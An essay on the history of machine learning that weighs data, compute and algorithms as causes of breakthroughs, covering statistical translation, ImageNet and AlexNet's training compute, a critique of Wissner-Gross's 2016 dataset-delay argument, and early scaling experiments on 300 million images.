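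Extra compute helped n-gram models mainly by letting researchers process more text. Counting the same million words a second time doubles every count, so the ratios between them stay the same. Extra compute could also be used to count longer sequences, but until the late 1990s models of four or five words were seldom much better than models of three, because the corpora were too small.

The order of events suggests that compute was the last input to arrive. Hundreds of billions of words were already online in 2001, four years before Och's talk. Saphra and colleagues argue that language researchers ignored the growth of computing power for too long and then caught up quickly. After that, each doubling of the text meant doubling the cost of the hardware or waiting for it to become cheaper. By 2013, an academic group with modest hardware and an efficient program called KenLM could convincingly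 win an annual contest for translation into English. But text scattered across the web has to be collected before it can serve as a corpus, and Google was already collecting it for its search engine.

Comparing languages, however, suggests that data was the limit. When Google launched its new translation service in 2006, it worked only between Arabic and English. The same computers could have processed any other pair of languages, but many pairs had too few translated sentences to learn from. Researchers had to assemble translations from sources such as the Bible, the parliamentary record of Nunavut in northern Canada and, after the 2010 earthquake, a hastily built collection in Haitian Creole. In 2023, Saphra and colleagues still judged machine translation impossible for the vast majority of the world's estimated 7,000 languages.

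### The advice against abstract representations

Halevy and colleagues ended by advising researchers to use unlabelled data, because there is much more of it than labelled data, and to trust that human language already has words for the important concepts. They recommended against abstract representations that match no word or phrase, such as clusters that a program finds, because these are hard to learn and check and tend to lose information.

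Researchers still follow Halevy and colleagues' advice to use unlabelled data, but not their advice against abstract representations. A table of phrases treats "the cat slept" and "the kitten slept" as unrelated entries, so counting one gives no information about the other. A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, which is the kind of representation that Halevy and colleagues distrusted. It learns similar lists for words that occur in similar contexts, so it can apply what it has learned about cats to kittens.

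Neural language models already existed as an alternative during this period. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published one in 2003, and another group had built one into a translation system by 2006. Few researchers took up the idea until 2014. Neural systems then swept the annual translation contests within about two years, and in 2016 Google Translate switched to one, replacing a statistical system that still relied on a table of phrases. Saphra and colleagues attribute the change largely to graphics chips, which made neural networks practical to train.

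Neural translation systems still needed suitable training text. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* includes a German sentence meaning "Look around you". A neural system trained only on translations of the Koran rendered it as "Take heed of your own souls", while one trained on film subtitles translated it correctly. Memorising text also remains useful alongside neural models. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a system that counts sequences of any length in a trillion tokens, and combining its predictions with those of neural language models improves the neural models' results.

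Saphra and colleagues note that Google's 2 trillion tokens of 2007 are comparable in size to the training data of modern large language models. Counting every sequence of up to five words in that much text takes about 10¹³ additions, leaving aside sorting and storage. Training a neural network with 10 billion parameters on it would take 1.2 × 10²³ operations by the rule C = 6ND, about ten billion times as many. Modern corpora are probably cleaner, which may explain some of the difference in results. But by 2007 at least one company had as much text as modern models are trained on, and it lacked both a practical method for using so much computing on each word and the computers to run one.

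## 2009 to 2014: ImageNet, graphics chips and the return of neural networks

By 2009 the photo-sharing site Flickr held more than 3 billion pictures, but unlike the text that Google counted, they didn't come with reliable labels for what they showed. Most of the collections that researchers used to train image-recognition programs held tens of thousands of pictures.

Fei-Fei Li had built one of these collections, Caltech 101, as a doctoral student. It contained 9,000 images in 101 categories, and she checked them herself over a few months. She noticed that recognition programs tended to do better with larger and more varied collections. According to Understanding AI, she later became obsessed with an estimate that the average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of objects. When she joined Princeton University in January 2007, she decided to build a dataset on that scale.

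### Collecting and labelling the photographs

The categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who had spent 20 years helping to build it, had the office next to Li's (Schwarz, *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*, 2025). WordNet has separate entries for a river bank and a bank that lends money. The entries form a tree, in which a husky is a kind of working dog and a working dog is a kind of dog.

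According to *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009), Li's group found pictures for each entry by typing its synonyms into several image search engines, which returned at most about a thousand results per query. To get more, they added the name of the broader category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about 10 percent of image search results showed the right thing, so the group gathered more than 10,000 candidates per entry, hoping to keep 500 to 1,000.

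People then had to check the candidates. An early plan called for 40,000 categories with 10,000 images each, and three checks of every image. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, a person can judge at most two images a second, so the plan would have taken one person at least 19 years without rest (400 million × 3 ÷ 2 = 600 million seconds). Li had meant to hire Princeton students but instead used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can do small tasks for pay. Between July 2008 and April 2010, 49,000 workers in 167 countries sorted through more than 160 million candidates.

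Workers made mistakes and disagreed, especially about fine distinctions, so the group put each image to a vote. It first had at least ten people judge a sample of images from each category to measure how reliable votes were for that category. A single "yes" made it 85 percent likely that a picture showed a cat, but only 69 percent likely that it showed a Burmese cat, so the group collected more votes per picture for Burmese cats. When other people later checked a sample of 80 categories, 99.7 percent of the labels were right.

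By the time of their 2009 paper, Deng and colleagues had collected 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories and planned to reach about 50 million images within two years. The collection eventually held 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories.

Many colleagues thought the project was a mistake. A mentor told Li in 2007 that she had "taken this idea way too far". Olga Russakovsky, who joined the project as a graduate student, recalls that prestige came from building models and that most people couldn't see why collecting data would be interesting. The 2009 conference gave ImageNet a poster slot instead of a talk.

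Large collections of images already existed. TinyImages, from 2008, held 80 million pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, taken straight from search engines, but probably only 10 to 25 percent of them matched their labels. Deng and colleagues tested whether checking the labels helped. A simple program labelled each new picture by finding the most similar pictures in the collection, first using the unchecked search results and then using the checked images, all shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The checked images gave better results, which agrees with Banko and Brill's finding that guessed labels barely helped.

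### The contest set and its winners

To interest other researchers, Li's group started a yearly contest in 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Contestants received about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. That was less than a tenth of the full ImageNet collection, but it averaged about 1,280 images per category, compared with 650 in the full collection. PASCAL VOC, an older yearly contest, had fewer than 20,000 images in 20 categories in 2010.

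For each test picture, a program guessed five categories, and the organisers counted an error if the correct one wasn't among them. This "top-5" rule allowed for photographs that show several things but have only one label. The table gives the results for teams that trained only on the contest's own images.

| Year | Winner | Method | Winner's error | Runner-up's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | Hand-designed features | 28.2% | 33.6% |
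| 2011 | Xerox and partner | Hand-designed features | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | Neural network | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Several neural networks | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | Larger neural network | 6.7% | 7.3% |

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, puts a trained person's error on this task at about 5 percent.

The winners of 2010 and 2011 summarised each picture with formulas that people had designed, for example to record the directions of edges in small patches. A support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two groups of examples, then learned to use those summaries to tell the categories apart. With 1.2 million labelled images, this approach reduced the error rate from 28.2 percent to 25.8 percent in a year. In 2012 the best entry without a neural network had an error rate of 26.2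 percent, although the organisers had changed some categories since 2011. After the 2011 contest, Li wondered whether the project was a bet she had lost.

The contest's first two years are therefore good evidence that the dataset alone wasn't enough. Adding a graphics chip wasn't enough either. The University of Amsterdam's team used one to train its support vector machine for the 2011 contest. It won at locating objects in pictures and came second at naming them, with an error of 31.0 percent.

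The later results are also evidence against a purely data-centred account. The winning error fell from 16.4 percent in 2012 to 6.7 percent in 2014, although the training and test images stayed the same. That drop of 9.7 points is about as large as AlexNet's lead over the runner-up. It must have come from better network designs and more compute, and researchers later tried to estimate statistically how much each contributed.

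### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, built AlexNet with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. It was a convolutional network, a type that Yann LeCun had developed about 20 years earlier to read handwritten digits. In such a network, a small filter slides across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so the network can recognise an edge or a patch of fur anywhere after learning it once. Each filter in AlexNet's first layer covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones.

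*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes a network with 60 million parameters and eight layers. The first five layers were convolutional, and in the last three every unit connected to every unit of the layer before. A document-reading network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers but only 60,000 parameters.

A network with so many parameters can overfit, meaning that it memorises its training pictures instead of learning what they have in common. Choosing one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the 1.2 million labels supplied roughly 12 million bits to set 60 million parameters. Krizhevsky and colleagues found this too little to prevent overfitting and used two main remedies.

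The group reduced overfitting partly through data augmentation, which means making altered copies of the training images. They shrank and cropped every picture to 256 by 256 pixels, then trained on random 224 by 224 squares taken from it or on mirror images of those squares. With 32 positions in each direction and two orientations, each picture had 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions, though these were very similar to one another. Without these copies, overfitting would have forced the group to use a much smaller network. They also varied the colours slightly.

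The other remedy was dropout. At each training step, it sets the output of each unit in two of the layers to zero with a probability of one half. A unit can't depend on particular other units, so it has to learn something useful in many combinations. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, so the group used extra compute to make up for a shortage of labelled pictures.

Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, video-game graphics cards that sold for about $500 each. The network didn't fit into one card's 3 gigabytes of memory, so the group put half on each card. Its top-5 error rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a one-card network with half as many filters in each convolutional layer. A simpler formula for each unit's output also saved time. In a test on a smaller dataset, a network using it learned six times as fast as one using the standard formula.

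AlexNet's error of 16.4 percent was 9.8 points lower than the runner-up's. Both teams had the same training images, so the lead came from the algorithm and the compute. Many accounts give AlexNet's error as 15.3 percent, a result from entries that also trained on the full ImageNet collection. More than ten times as many labelled pictures improved the result by only 1.1 points, though the entries may also have differed in other ways. The network may have been too small to benefit more. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that its size was limited mainly by the graphics cards' memory and by how long they were willing to train it.

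### Could an ordinary processor have done it?

The rule C = 6 × N × D underestimates the compute for a convolutional network, because each filter's weights are used at many positions in every picture. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* counts the operations directly. One picture takes about 10⁹ multiplications, each with an addition, on the way forward. The way back costs twice as much, and the network went through 1.2 million pictures 90 times:

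10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The two cards could together perform at most 3.2 × 10¹² operations a second. To finish in five and a half days, or 475,000 seconds, they must have averaged about 1.4 × 10¹², or 43 percent of their top speed. An ordinary four-core processor of the time could perform at most about 0.2 × 10¹² operations a second. If it had also run at 43 percent of its top speed, training would have taken 7.6 million seconds, or about three months.

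Measured speeds suggest that training AlexNet on a processor would have taken longer. Dan Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory, timed the same kind of network on both types of chip in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011). One pass through the training images took 35 minutes on a graphics card and more than 35 hours on a processor, a ratio of about 60. AlexNet trained on two cards for five and a half days, or 11 card-days, which at that ratio would be 660 days on a processor. The ratio was closer to 10 for small networks, so AlexNet would probably have taken between three months and two years.

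The estimate for 2005 is rougher. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) calculates that a fast processor from 2011 was more than 60,000 times as fast as one from 1991. That is an average gain of 73 percent a year, or a factor of about 47 from 2005 to 2012. Work that took three months on a 2012 processor would therefore have taken about 11 years on one from 2005. Processor speeds didn't rise that evenly, so the figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

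Graphics cards of the period wouldn't have helped nearly as much as those of 2012. *CHAOS* (2017) cites an experiment in which a GeForce 7800 card ran a convolutional network only 4.11 times as fast as a Pentium 4 processor. One such card would have cut the 11 years to a little under three. Until 2007, programmers also had to express their calculations as operations for drawing pictures, according to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010).

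Training a neural network is much harder to divide among machines than counting words. AlexNet adjusted its parameters after every 128 pictures, about 840,000 times in all, and each adjustment depended on the one before. In theory, the processor cores that Google used for translation in 2005 could have trained AlexNet in days, but Cireşan and colleagues wrote in 2012 that delays in moving data between processors kept such systems from solving the problem of slow training.

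A group could therefore have trained the finished AlexNet once on a single processor in 2012. Designing it on a processor would have been much harder, because researchers choose the number and size of the layers largely by trial and error. Ten training runs, one after another, would have taken about eight weeks on the two graphics cards and at least two years on the processor.

### Graphics chips without ImageNet

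Cireşan's group had fast neural networks running on graphics cards well before AlexNet. In his anniversary essay *2011*, Schmidhuber (2021), one of the group's leaders, lists four contests in a row that its network won between May 2011 and September 2012, including one for recognising German traffic signs. The group reported in 2012 that networks trained on 26,640 pictures of signs misread 0.54 percent of the test pictures, about half the human error rate. Training took 37 hours on four graphics cards.

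In 2011, Cireşan and colleagues came close to comparing data with compute directly. They trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 10 categories, with and without copies of the photographs shifted by up to 5 percent.

| Filters per layer | Shifted copies | Error | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 28.9% | 93 |
| 100 | Yes | 20.3% | 111 |
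| 200 | Yes | 19.9% | 248 |
| 300 | Yes | 19.5% | 532 |
| 400 | Yes | 19.5% | 875 |

Shifting the photographs cut the error by 8.6 points and made each pass take about a fifth longer. Widening the network from 100 to 400 filters made each pass take nearly eight times as long but cut the error by less than one point. With only 50,000 photographs, the networks lacked varied examples, and faster chips could do little to fix that. Shifted copies aren't new photographs, so the table may well understate the benefit of more data. The group concluded that convolutional networks were the best image recognisers available "provided there is a labeled dataset of sufficient size."

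The group had a large dataset as well as graphics chips. Its 2012 report also covers handwritten Chinese characters, with about 939,000 training examples in 3,755 categories, nearly three-quarters as many examples as the ImageNet contest provided and almost four times as many categories. The network misread 6.5 percent of the characters, compared with 10 percent for the best earlier method, and would have needed more than a year to train without graphics chips. Yet computer vision researchers didn't abandon their methods until after AlexNet, so the number of labelled examples alone can't explain the change. Photographs vary far more than isolated characters in position, lighting and background, so success with characters was weak evidence that a network could recognise a zebra behind a fence.

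The order in which the inputs arrived doesn't single out data either, because the last to arrive was an algorithm. Contestants had the ImageNet training images from 2010, and Cireşan's group was using GTX 580 cards by January 2011, but dropout was still new when Krizhevsky and colleagues used it in 2012. AlexNet might still have won without dropout, though by a smaller margin.

### What the participants said

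Most participants stress the input they worked on. Li credits all three inputs, but also says that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data". Russakovsky, who helped run the contest, told Schwarz, "Without the data, you can't get the results." Schmidhuber attributes his group's victories to a very fast program for graphics chips.

Hinton was recommending graphics cards before he used ImageNet. In 2009 his group trained a speech-recognition network on Nvidia hardware, and the results surprised him. He recalls telling "a thousand machine-learning researchers they should go and buy Nvidia cards".

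Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote in 2012 that large convolutional networks had required too much computation to apply to high-resolution images, but that graphics chips were now powerful enough and datasets such as ImageNet contained enough labelled examples to avoid severe overfitting. They expected that simply waiting for "faster GPUs and bigger datasets" would improve their results. Their account deserves more weight than the later recollections because they wrote it at the time and had struggled with both the cards' limited memory and the shortage of labels.

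### A test that sceptics accepted

ImageNet also gave Hinton's group a way to convince people who distrusted neural networks. One sceptic, a computer vision researcher writing in Communications of the ACM, recalls telling Hinton that the field would want results on the real-world datasets it used. ImageNet met that demand, unlike datasets of traffic signs and handwriting. The organisers kept the labels of the test images secret and scored every entry themselves, so nobody could suspect the Toronto group of choosing a favourable test. LeCun stood up and called the results proof when Krizhevsky presented them in Florence in October 2012.

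Other teams switched to convolutional networks within a year. Most of the 24 teams that entered the contest in 2013 used them, as did almost all of the 36 that entered in 2014. The contest had attracted 21 teams in its first three years combined.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* argues that a large labelled dataset doesn't drive progress by itself and that a shared competition does. The speed of the change after 2012 supports this, and the contest did convince other people that AlexNet worked. But it can't have caused AlexNet's low error, because a network trained privately on the same images would have recognised them just as well. PASCAL VOC had also offered a respected yearly competition since 2005, with standard scoring and secret test labels. It had fewer than 20,000 images in 2010, and a network of AlexNet's size could have failed on so few, since Krizhevsky and colleagues had trouble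 with overfitting even on 1.2 million.

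## 2016: the argument from the delay between datasets and breakthroughs

ImageNet is one of six cases in a 2016 essay by Alexander Wissner-Gross for Edge, a website that asks scientists a question each year. He began with 1967, when two founders of AI expected to solve computer vision in a summer. Almost half a century later, machines were only just approaching human performance. To find out what had taken so long, he looked at the most publicized AI advances of the previous thirty years. For each one, he counted how many years earlier its main algorithm had been published and its main dataset had become available.

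| Breakthrough, as Wissner-Gross describes it | Main algorithm | Age in years | Main dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994: human-level recognition of spontaneous speech | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
| 1997: Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| 2005: Google translates Arabic and Chinese into English | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
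| 2011: Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents, mainly reference works and books | 1 |
| 2014: GoogLeNet nears human performance at naming objects | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet contest images | 4 |
| 2015: a DeepMind program matches people at 29 Atari games | Q-learning | 23 | More than 50 Atari games | 2 |
| Mean | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross suggested that the published algorithms behind breakthroughs often go unused until a large, high-quality dataset appears. If so, prioritizing new datasets might bring breakthroughs ten times faster than working on algorithms alone.

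The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. The dataset is newer than the algorithm in all six rows, which would happen only once in 2⁶ = 64 tries if either order were equally likely. But the table has no column for compute, and Wissner-Gross mentions hardware only in passing, as something researchers optimise an old algorithm for once they have the data. Several rows also misdescribe the breakthrough or its dataset.

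### Speech recognition in 1994

In 1994, no machine recognised spontaneous speech as well as people did. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, a survey from the period, says the *Wall Street Journal* recordings consist largely of people reading sentences aloud. A Cambridge University team's system for these recordings had the lowest error rate in three of the four tests it entered in a US government evaluation in November 1993. The team then tried its methods on Switchboard, the collection of telephone conversations. Odell, Valtchev and colleagues report in *Recent Developments in the HTK Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition System* that the system got 57.7 percent of words wrong after training on 2.6 hours of conversation. A larger version trained on more than 40 hours still got 49.5 percent wrong.

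People make far fewer mistakes than machines. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, puts the human error rate on Switchboard at about 4 percent, compared with 43 percent for a leading machine. He also describes an experiment in which people held a conversation and later read a transcript of it aloud. A recogniser got 52.6 percent of the words wrong in the conversation and 28.8 percent in the reading, so the spontaneous style accounted for nearly half of the errors in the conversation. Van Leeuwen, van den Berg and Steeneken (1995), in *Human benchmarks for speaker independent large vocabulary recognition performance*, measured error rates on newspaper sentences of 2.6 percent for native listeners and 12.6 percent for machines.

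The neural network Deep Speech 2 became competitive with human transcribers on read speech in 2015, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025). Microsoft announced parity on conversational speech in October 2016, some months after Wissner-Gross's essay. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) measured error rates of 5.9 percent for professional transcribers and 5.8 percent for their own system on the same Switchboard test. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) at IBM disagreed in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, where they maintained that machines had not yet reached human performance.

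If Microsoft's result counts as the breakthrough, its best-known dataset was 25 years old, because Switchboard dates from 1990 and 1991. Using 25 instead of 3 raises the mean age of the datasets from 2.7 to 6.3 years. The rest of the conversational data came from Fisher, a collection made in the early 2000s that had been available for about a decade. Xiong and colleagues credit several kinds of neural network whose basic structures researchers had also known for a long time. The last thing to arrive may therefore have been faster hardware or the "careful engineering" that Xiong and colleagues describe.

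Speech recognition did improve greatly around 1994, when error rates in the US government's programme fell by a factor of five in five years. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* attributes this to shared corpora, better models of sounds and word order, and computers and search methods fast enough to finish a large experiment overnight. More recordings of the *Wall Street Journal* helped only moderately. Odell and colleagues cut errors by a quarter when they went from 14 to 66 hours of recordings, or about 12 percent per doubling. That may be why other experiments that only doubled the recordings found no significant improvement.

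### Deep Blue's chips and its game collection

A chess program looks ahead by assuming that each side will always choose its best move. A formula scores the position at the end of each line of play, and the program works backwards from those scores to choose a move. It can skip most lines, because one strong reply is enough to rule out a move without checking the other replies. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning, and NegaScout is a refined version of it.

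*IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes the 480 custom chips in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov. Together they examined 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in a three-minute move. A general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue did the work of a machine performing about 8 × 10¹² operations a second. Hsu, who designed the hardware, had followed the same approach in his earlier chess machines, partly to see what would happen if a strong chess computer of the early 1980s ran a thousand times faster.

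The 700,000 grandmaster games played a smaller part. They influenced Deep Blue's choice of moves early in a game, but the program didn't learn to play from them as AlexNet learned from ImageNet. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list effective use of the games among the reasons for the victory, along with the search chip, the parallel design, the search methods and the scoring formula. The abstract of an earlier paper, Hsu, Campbell and Hoane's *Deep Blue System Overview*, mentions custom circuits, parallel search and new search algorithms but no collection of games. Deep Blue would probably have played some openings worse without the games, but it needed the chips to search deeply enough to challenge a world champion.

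Compute wasn't sufficient either. Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games of their 1996 match, but he had found its weaknesses by then and won the last two. Hsu concluded that speed alone had apparently not been enough. For the 1997 match, his team put as much chess knowledge as possible on a revised chip and treated speed as secondary. The programmers could also change the weight of each feature of a position, and did so between games. Chess knowledge was the main thing the 1996 machine lacked, and the team wrote it into the hardware and software instead of waiting for a new dataset.

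### Watson and the Atari player

Watson, IBM's quiz machine, searched a stored collection of documents for possible answers and weighed the evidence for each. Wissner-Gross counts one year from the dataset to the victory because IBM's copies of the documents dated from 2010. But Wikipedia, one of the main sources, had existed since 2001. The collection was also not unusually large. IBM gives its size as under 1 terabyte after processing, small enough, according to a page on IBM's support site, to fit on a USB drive from a local computer shop.

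The hardware was fairly ordinary as well. Watson ran on 90 of IBM's midrange Power 750 servers, with 2,880 processor cores in total, and IBM (2011) estimated that it would rank about 114th among the world's supercomputers. IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion* says that a team of more than two dozen scientists, engineers and programmers took five years to perfect the system. Since the documents and powerful enough computers were available earlier, the team's software was probably the last input to arrive.

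The Atari player raises a different problem, which is whether its dataset was a dataset at all. DeepMind's program used Q-learning, which estimates how many points each possible action will eventually bring. Write Q(s, a) for the estimate for action a in situation s. If the action earns r points and leads to situation s′, the program corrects its estimate as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

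Here max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best next action, γ sets how much later points count, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for jumping is 10 points, the program jumps and earns 5, and the estimate for the best next action is 8. With γ = 1 and α = 0.1, the estimate for jumping rises to 10 + 0.1 × (5 + 8 − 10) = 10.3. DeepMind's version used a neural network to make these estimates from the screen image.

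Every correction needs an example of an action and its result. The Arcade Learning Environment, the collection that Wissner-Gross names, contains no such examples. It simulates the games and reports the score, and the program creates its own examples by playing. At 60 pictures a second, ten days of play produces about 52 million pictures. A computer that runs the simulation at ten times the speed of a console could produce them in one day. Such a collection is better described as a training environment, a task with a score in which a model learns by trying. People have to choose the games and build the simulator, but after that compute produces the data.

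The two remaining rows are more accurate, since Google's translation system did use newly collected web text and GoogLeNet did depend on ImageNet's labels.

### Adding a column for compute

The obvious addition to Wissner-Gross's table is the date when each system's builders could first have afforded as much computing as it used. The hardware provides a reasonable estimate of that date for three of the six breakthroughs.

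| Breakthrough | Hardware | Affordable from | Years before the breakthrough | Age of dataset, from the essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 1994 | One Hewlett-Packard 735 workstation | 1993 | 1 | 3 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 480 custom chess chips | 1997 | 0 | 6 |
| Watson, 2011 | 90 midrange servers | 2010 | 1 | 1 |

The workstation date comes from a 1993 demonstration of real-time dictation with a 20,000-word vocabulary. Until shortly before then, researchers had expected this to need special chips or several processors, according to *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*. Deep Blue's date is the date of its revised chip. Watson's could be earlier, because Watson first ran on a few racks of a BlueGene/P supercomputer. According to IT Jungle (2011), that machine was not particularly new even in April 2009, and IBM switched to the midrange servers in 2010 partly to advertise them.

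It is harder to date when enough compute became available for the other three breakthroughs. Google used more than a thousand processor cores for translation in 2005, but it's unclear when it could first have devoted that many to the task. Training AlexNet would have taken about 11 years on a processor from 2005, so enough compute for GoogLeNet probably arrived less than ten years before 2014. That estimate is too imprecise to compare with the 4 years between ImageNet and GoogLeNet. The Atari player needed compute both to train its network and to run the games.

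In the three cases with dates, compute arrived 0.7 years before the breakthrough on average and the dataset 3.3 years before. By Wissner-Gross's own reasoning, compute would then be the more likely limit. But when compute becomes affordable depends on the budget. Workstations became about a hundred times faster in the decade before 1994, doubling in speed every year and a half. A laboratory willing to buy four times as many machines, and able to divide the work among them, could have had the same computing power three years earlier. Hsu says that a customer with enough money could have used the same chips as Deep Blue to build a chess machine more than a hundred times as fast. So the short delays for compute partly reflect the habit of buying the newest hardware.

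Wissner-Gross is still right that algorithms were published long before the breakthroughs that used them. Convolutional networks and Q-learning were more than twenty years old when they produced the results in his table, so inventing the basic method was clearly not the last step. However, an algorithm that needs a thousand times more computing power than anyone has will take just as long to produce a breakthrough as one that needs a dataset nobody has collected. The long delays suggest that algorithms were not the limiting factor, but they don't show whether data or computing power was.

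### Why the latest dataset usually looks recent

Wissner-Gross dates the inputs in a way that favours his conclusion. He dates algorithms from an early version and says that the breakthrough used a "variant" of it, but he dates several datasets from their latest update. Watson's data, for example, would be 10 years old instead of 1 if counted from the launch of Wikipedia. If he had dated algorithms by their latest version too, GoogLeNet's would have been new in 2014, because its network design was new.

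Any system trained on web text will also appear to come soon after its dataset, because its builders download a new copy of the text when they start. That is why the delay for Google's translation system is zero, even though hundreds of billions of words were already online in 2001.

A short delay would be common even if datasets had no effect on breakthroughs. Suppose researchers in a field release useful datasets at random times, one every 2.7 years on average. At any moment, the most recent one will be 2.7 years old on average, the same as the mean delay in Wissner-Gross's table. Someone who starts from a breakthrough and looks back for its dataset will tend to find a recent one, since researchers usually prefer newer and larger datasets.

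Starting from successes also leaves out the datasets that never led to a breakthrough, or led to one only after decades. Switchboard dates from 1991, but the claim of human parity came only in 2016. TinyImages and PASCAL VOC, two image collections older than ImageNet, have no breakthrough in the table. Six successes therefore can't show how often a breakthrough follows a new dataset.

In some cases, people may also have created a dataset because success was already near. Machine error rates on Resource Management, a US government collection of sentences about ships with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, fell from about 20 percent to 3.6 percent in roughly four years, according to Lippmann. Xiong and colleagues describe a series of progressively harder tasks, in which the newspaper recordings came next, followed by broadcast news. If funders order a harder test once machines have nearly mastered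 the previous one, datasets will appear shortly before breakthroughs even if faster computers are responsible for the progress.

### What a fair test would need

Neil Thompson and Yash Sherry at MIT studied algorithms in a way that avoids choosing only successes. They took their cases from 57 textbooks and nearly 1,140 research papers. They traced the history of 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one problem, such as sorting a list (VentureBeat, *Improved algorithms may be more important for AI performance than faster hardware*). *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Thompson and Sherry, 2022) reports that roughly half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had improved enough to transform how people use them. A list of famous algorithms would have come mostly from that 14 percent. Textbooks are biased too, since they leave out problems that nobody made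 any progress on, but that bias is much milder.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, also measured hardware. She compared the two inputs over time in six areas and found that gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as those from better hardware. Neither study measures the effect of datasets, but a test of Wissner-Gross's idea could choose cases as Thompson and Sherry did and compare inputs as Grace did.

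Such a test could take every recognition, translation and game-playing task that had a regular public contest over some period, including the ones where progress stalled. For each year, researchers would record the best score, the largest suitable dataset, the compute that the best system used and the algorithms available, and date all the inputs by the same rule. They would also have to define a breakthrough beforehand, for example as a year in which the error rate fell by at least a third. They could then fit an equation such as

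log-odds of a breakthrough = a + b × (1 if a larger dataset appeared in the past three years, otherwise 0) + c × (doublings of compute in the past three years)

If datasets drove breakthroughs, b would be clearly above zero even after allowing for compute. If compute did, c would be.

Testing whether breakthroughs are more likely soon after a dataset is released would take a lot of data. A study that followed 20 tasks for 20 years would cover 400 task-years and might record 40 breakthroughs. If 100 of those task-years came soon after the release of a dataset, and this doubled the chance of a breakthrough from 8 to 16 percent, we would expect 16 breakthroughs in those 100 task-years and 24 in the other 300. The difference between the two rates is about twice the typical random error, so even an effect this strong would only just stand out from chance.

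The equation would still not show whether datasets appear because success is near. The most useful cases for testing this are datasets that exist for reasons unrelated to progress in AI, such as the Canadian Hansard and IBM's antitrust testimony. Graphics chips are a similar case for compute, because they were first made for video games.

Rerunning old systems with less data or less computing power would separate the effects of the two more directly. A researcher could train GoogLeNet on PASCAL VOC's small collection with modern hardware, and then train it on ImageNet with no more computing power than a laboratory could afford in 2005. If the results were far worse with the small collection but only slightly worse with the limited computing power, data would be the better explanation for that breakthrough. The equivalent test for Deep Blue would be to play one series of games without the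 grandmaster collection and another with one chip instead of 480.

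## 2017 to 2022: scaling laws put data and compute in one equation

Researchers can separate the effects of data and compute by running experiments, but not by comparing the ages of datasets and algorithms. In 2017, groups at Google and Baidu trained networks on datasets of many sizes to see how the error changed. OpenAI and DeepMind later did the same with language models, and fitted equations that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of text it was trained on.

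### Three hundred million photographs

Chips had become much faster and networks much larger since AlexNet, but image-recognition researchers were still training on the same million or so ImageNet pictures. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues used JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million images in 18,291 categories. An algorithm had labelled the images using web pages, links and users' behaviour, and about 20 percent of the labels were wrong. Some pictures labelled "tortoise" showed tortoise-shell glasses.

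The group first trained a network with 101 layers to label these pictures, then trained it further on a smaller dataset to find objects in photographs. Its score at finding objects rose with the logarithm of the number of JFT images, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. Using JFT instead of ImageNet helped larger networks more, adding 3 points for a network with 152 layers but only 1.87 for one with 50. An earlier study had found that gains levelled off with 100 million Flickr photographs, and Sun and colleagues suspected that this was because its networks, which included AlexNet, were too small.

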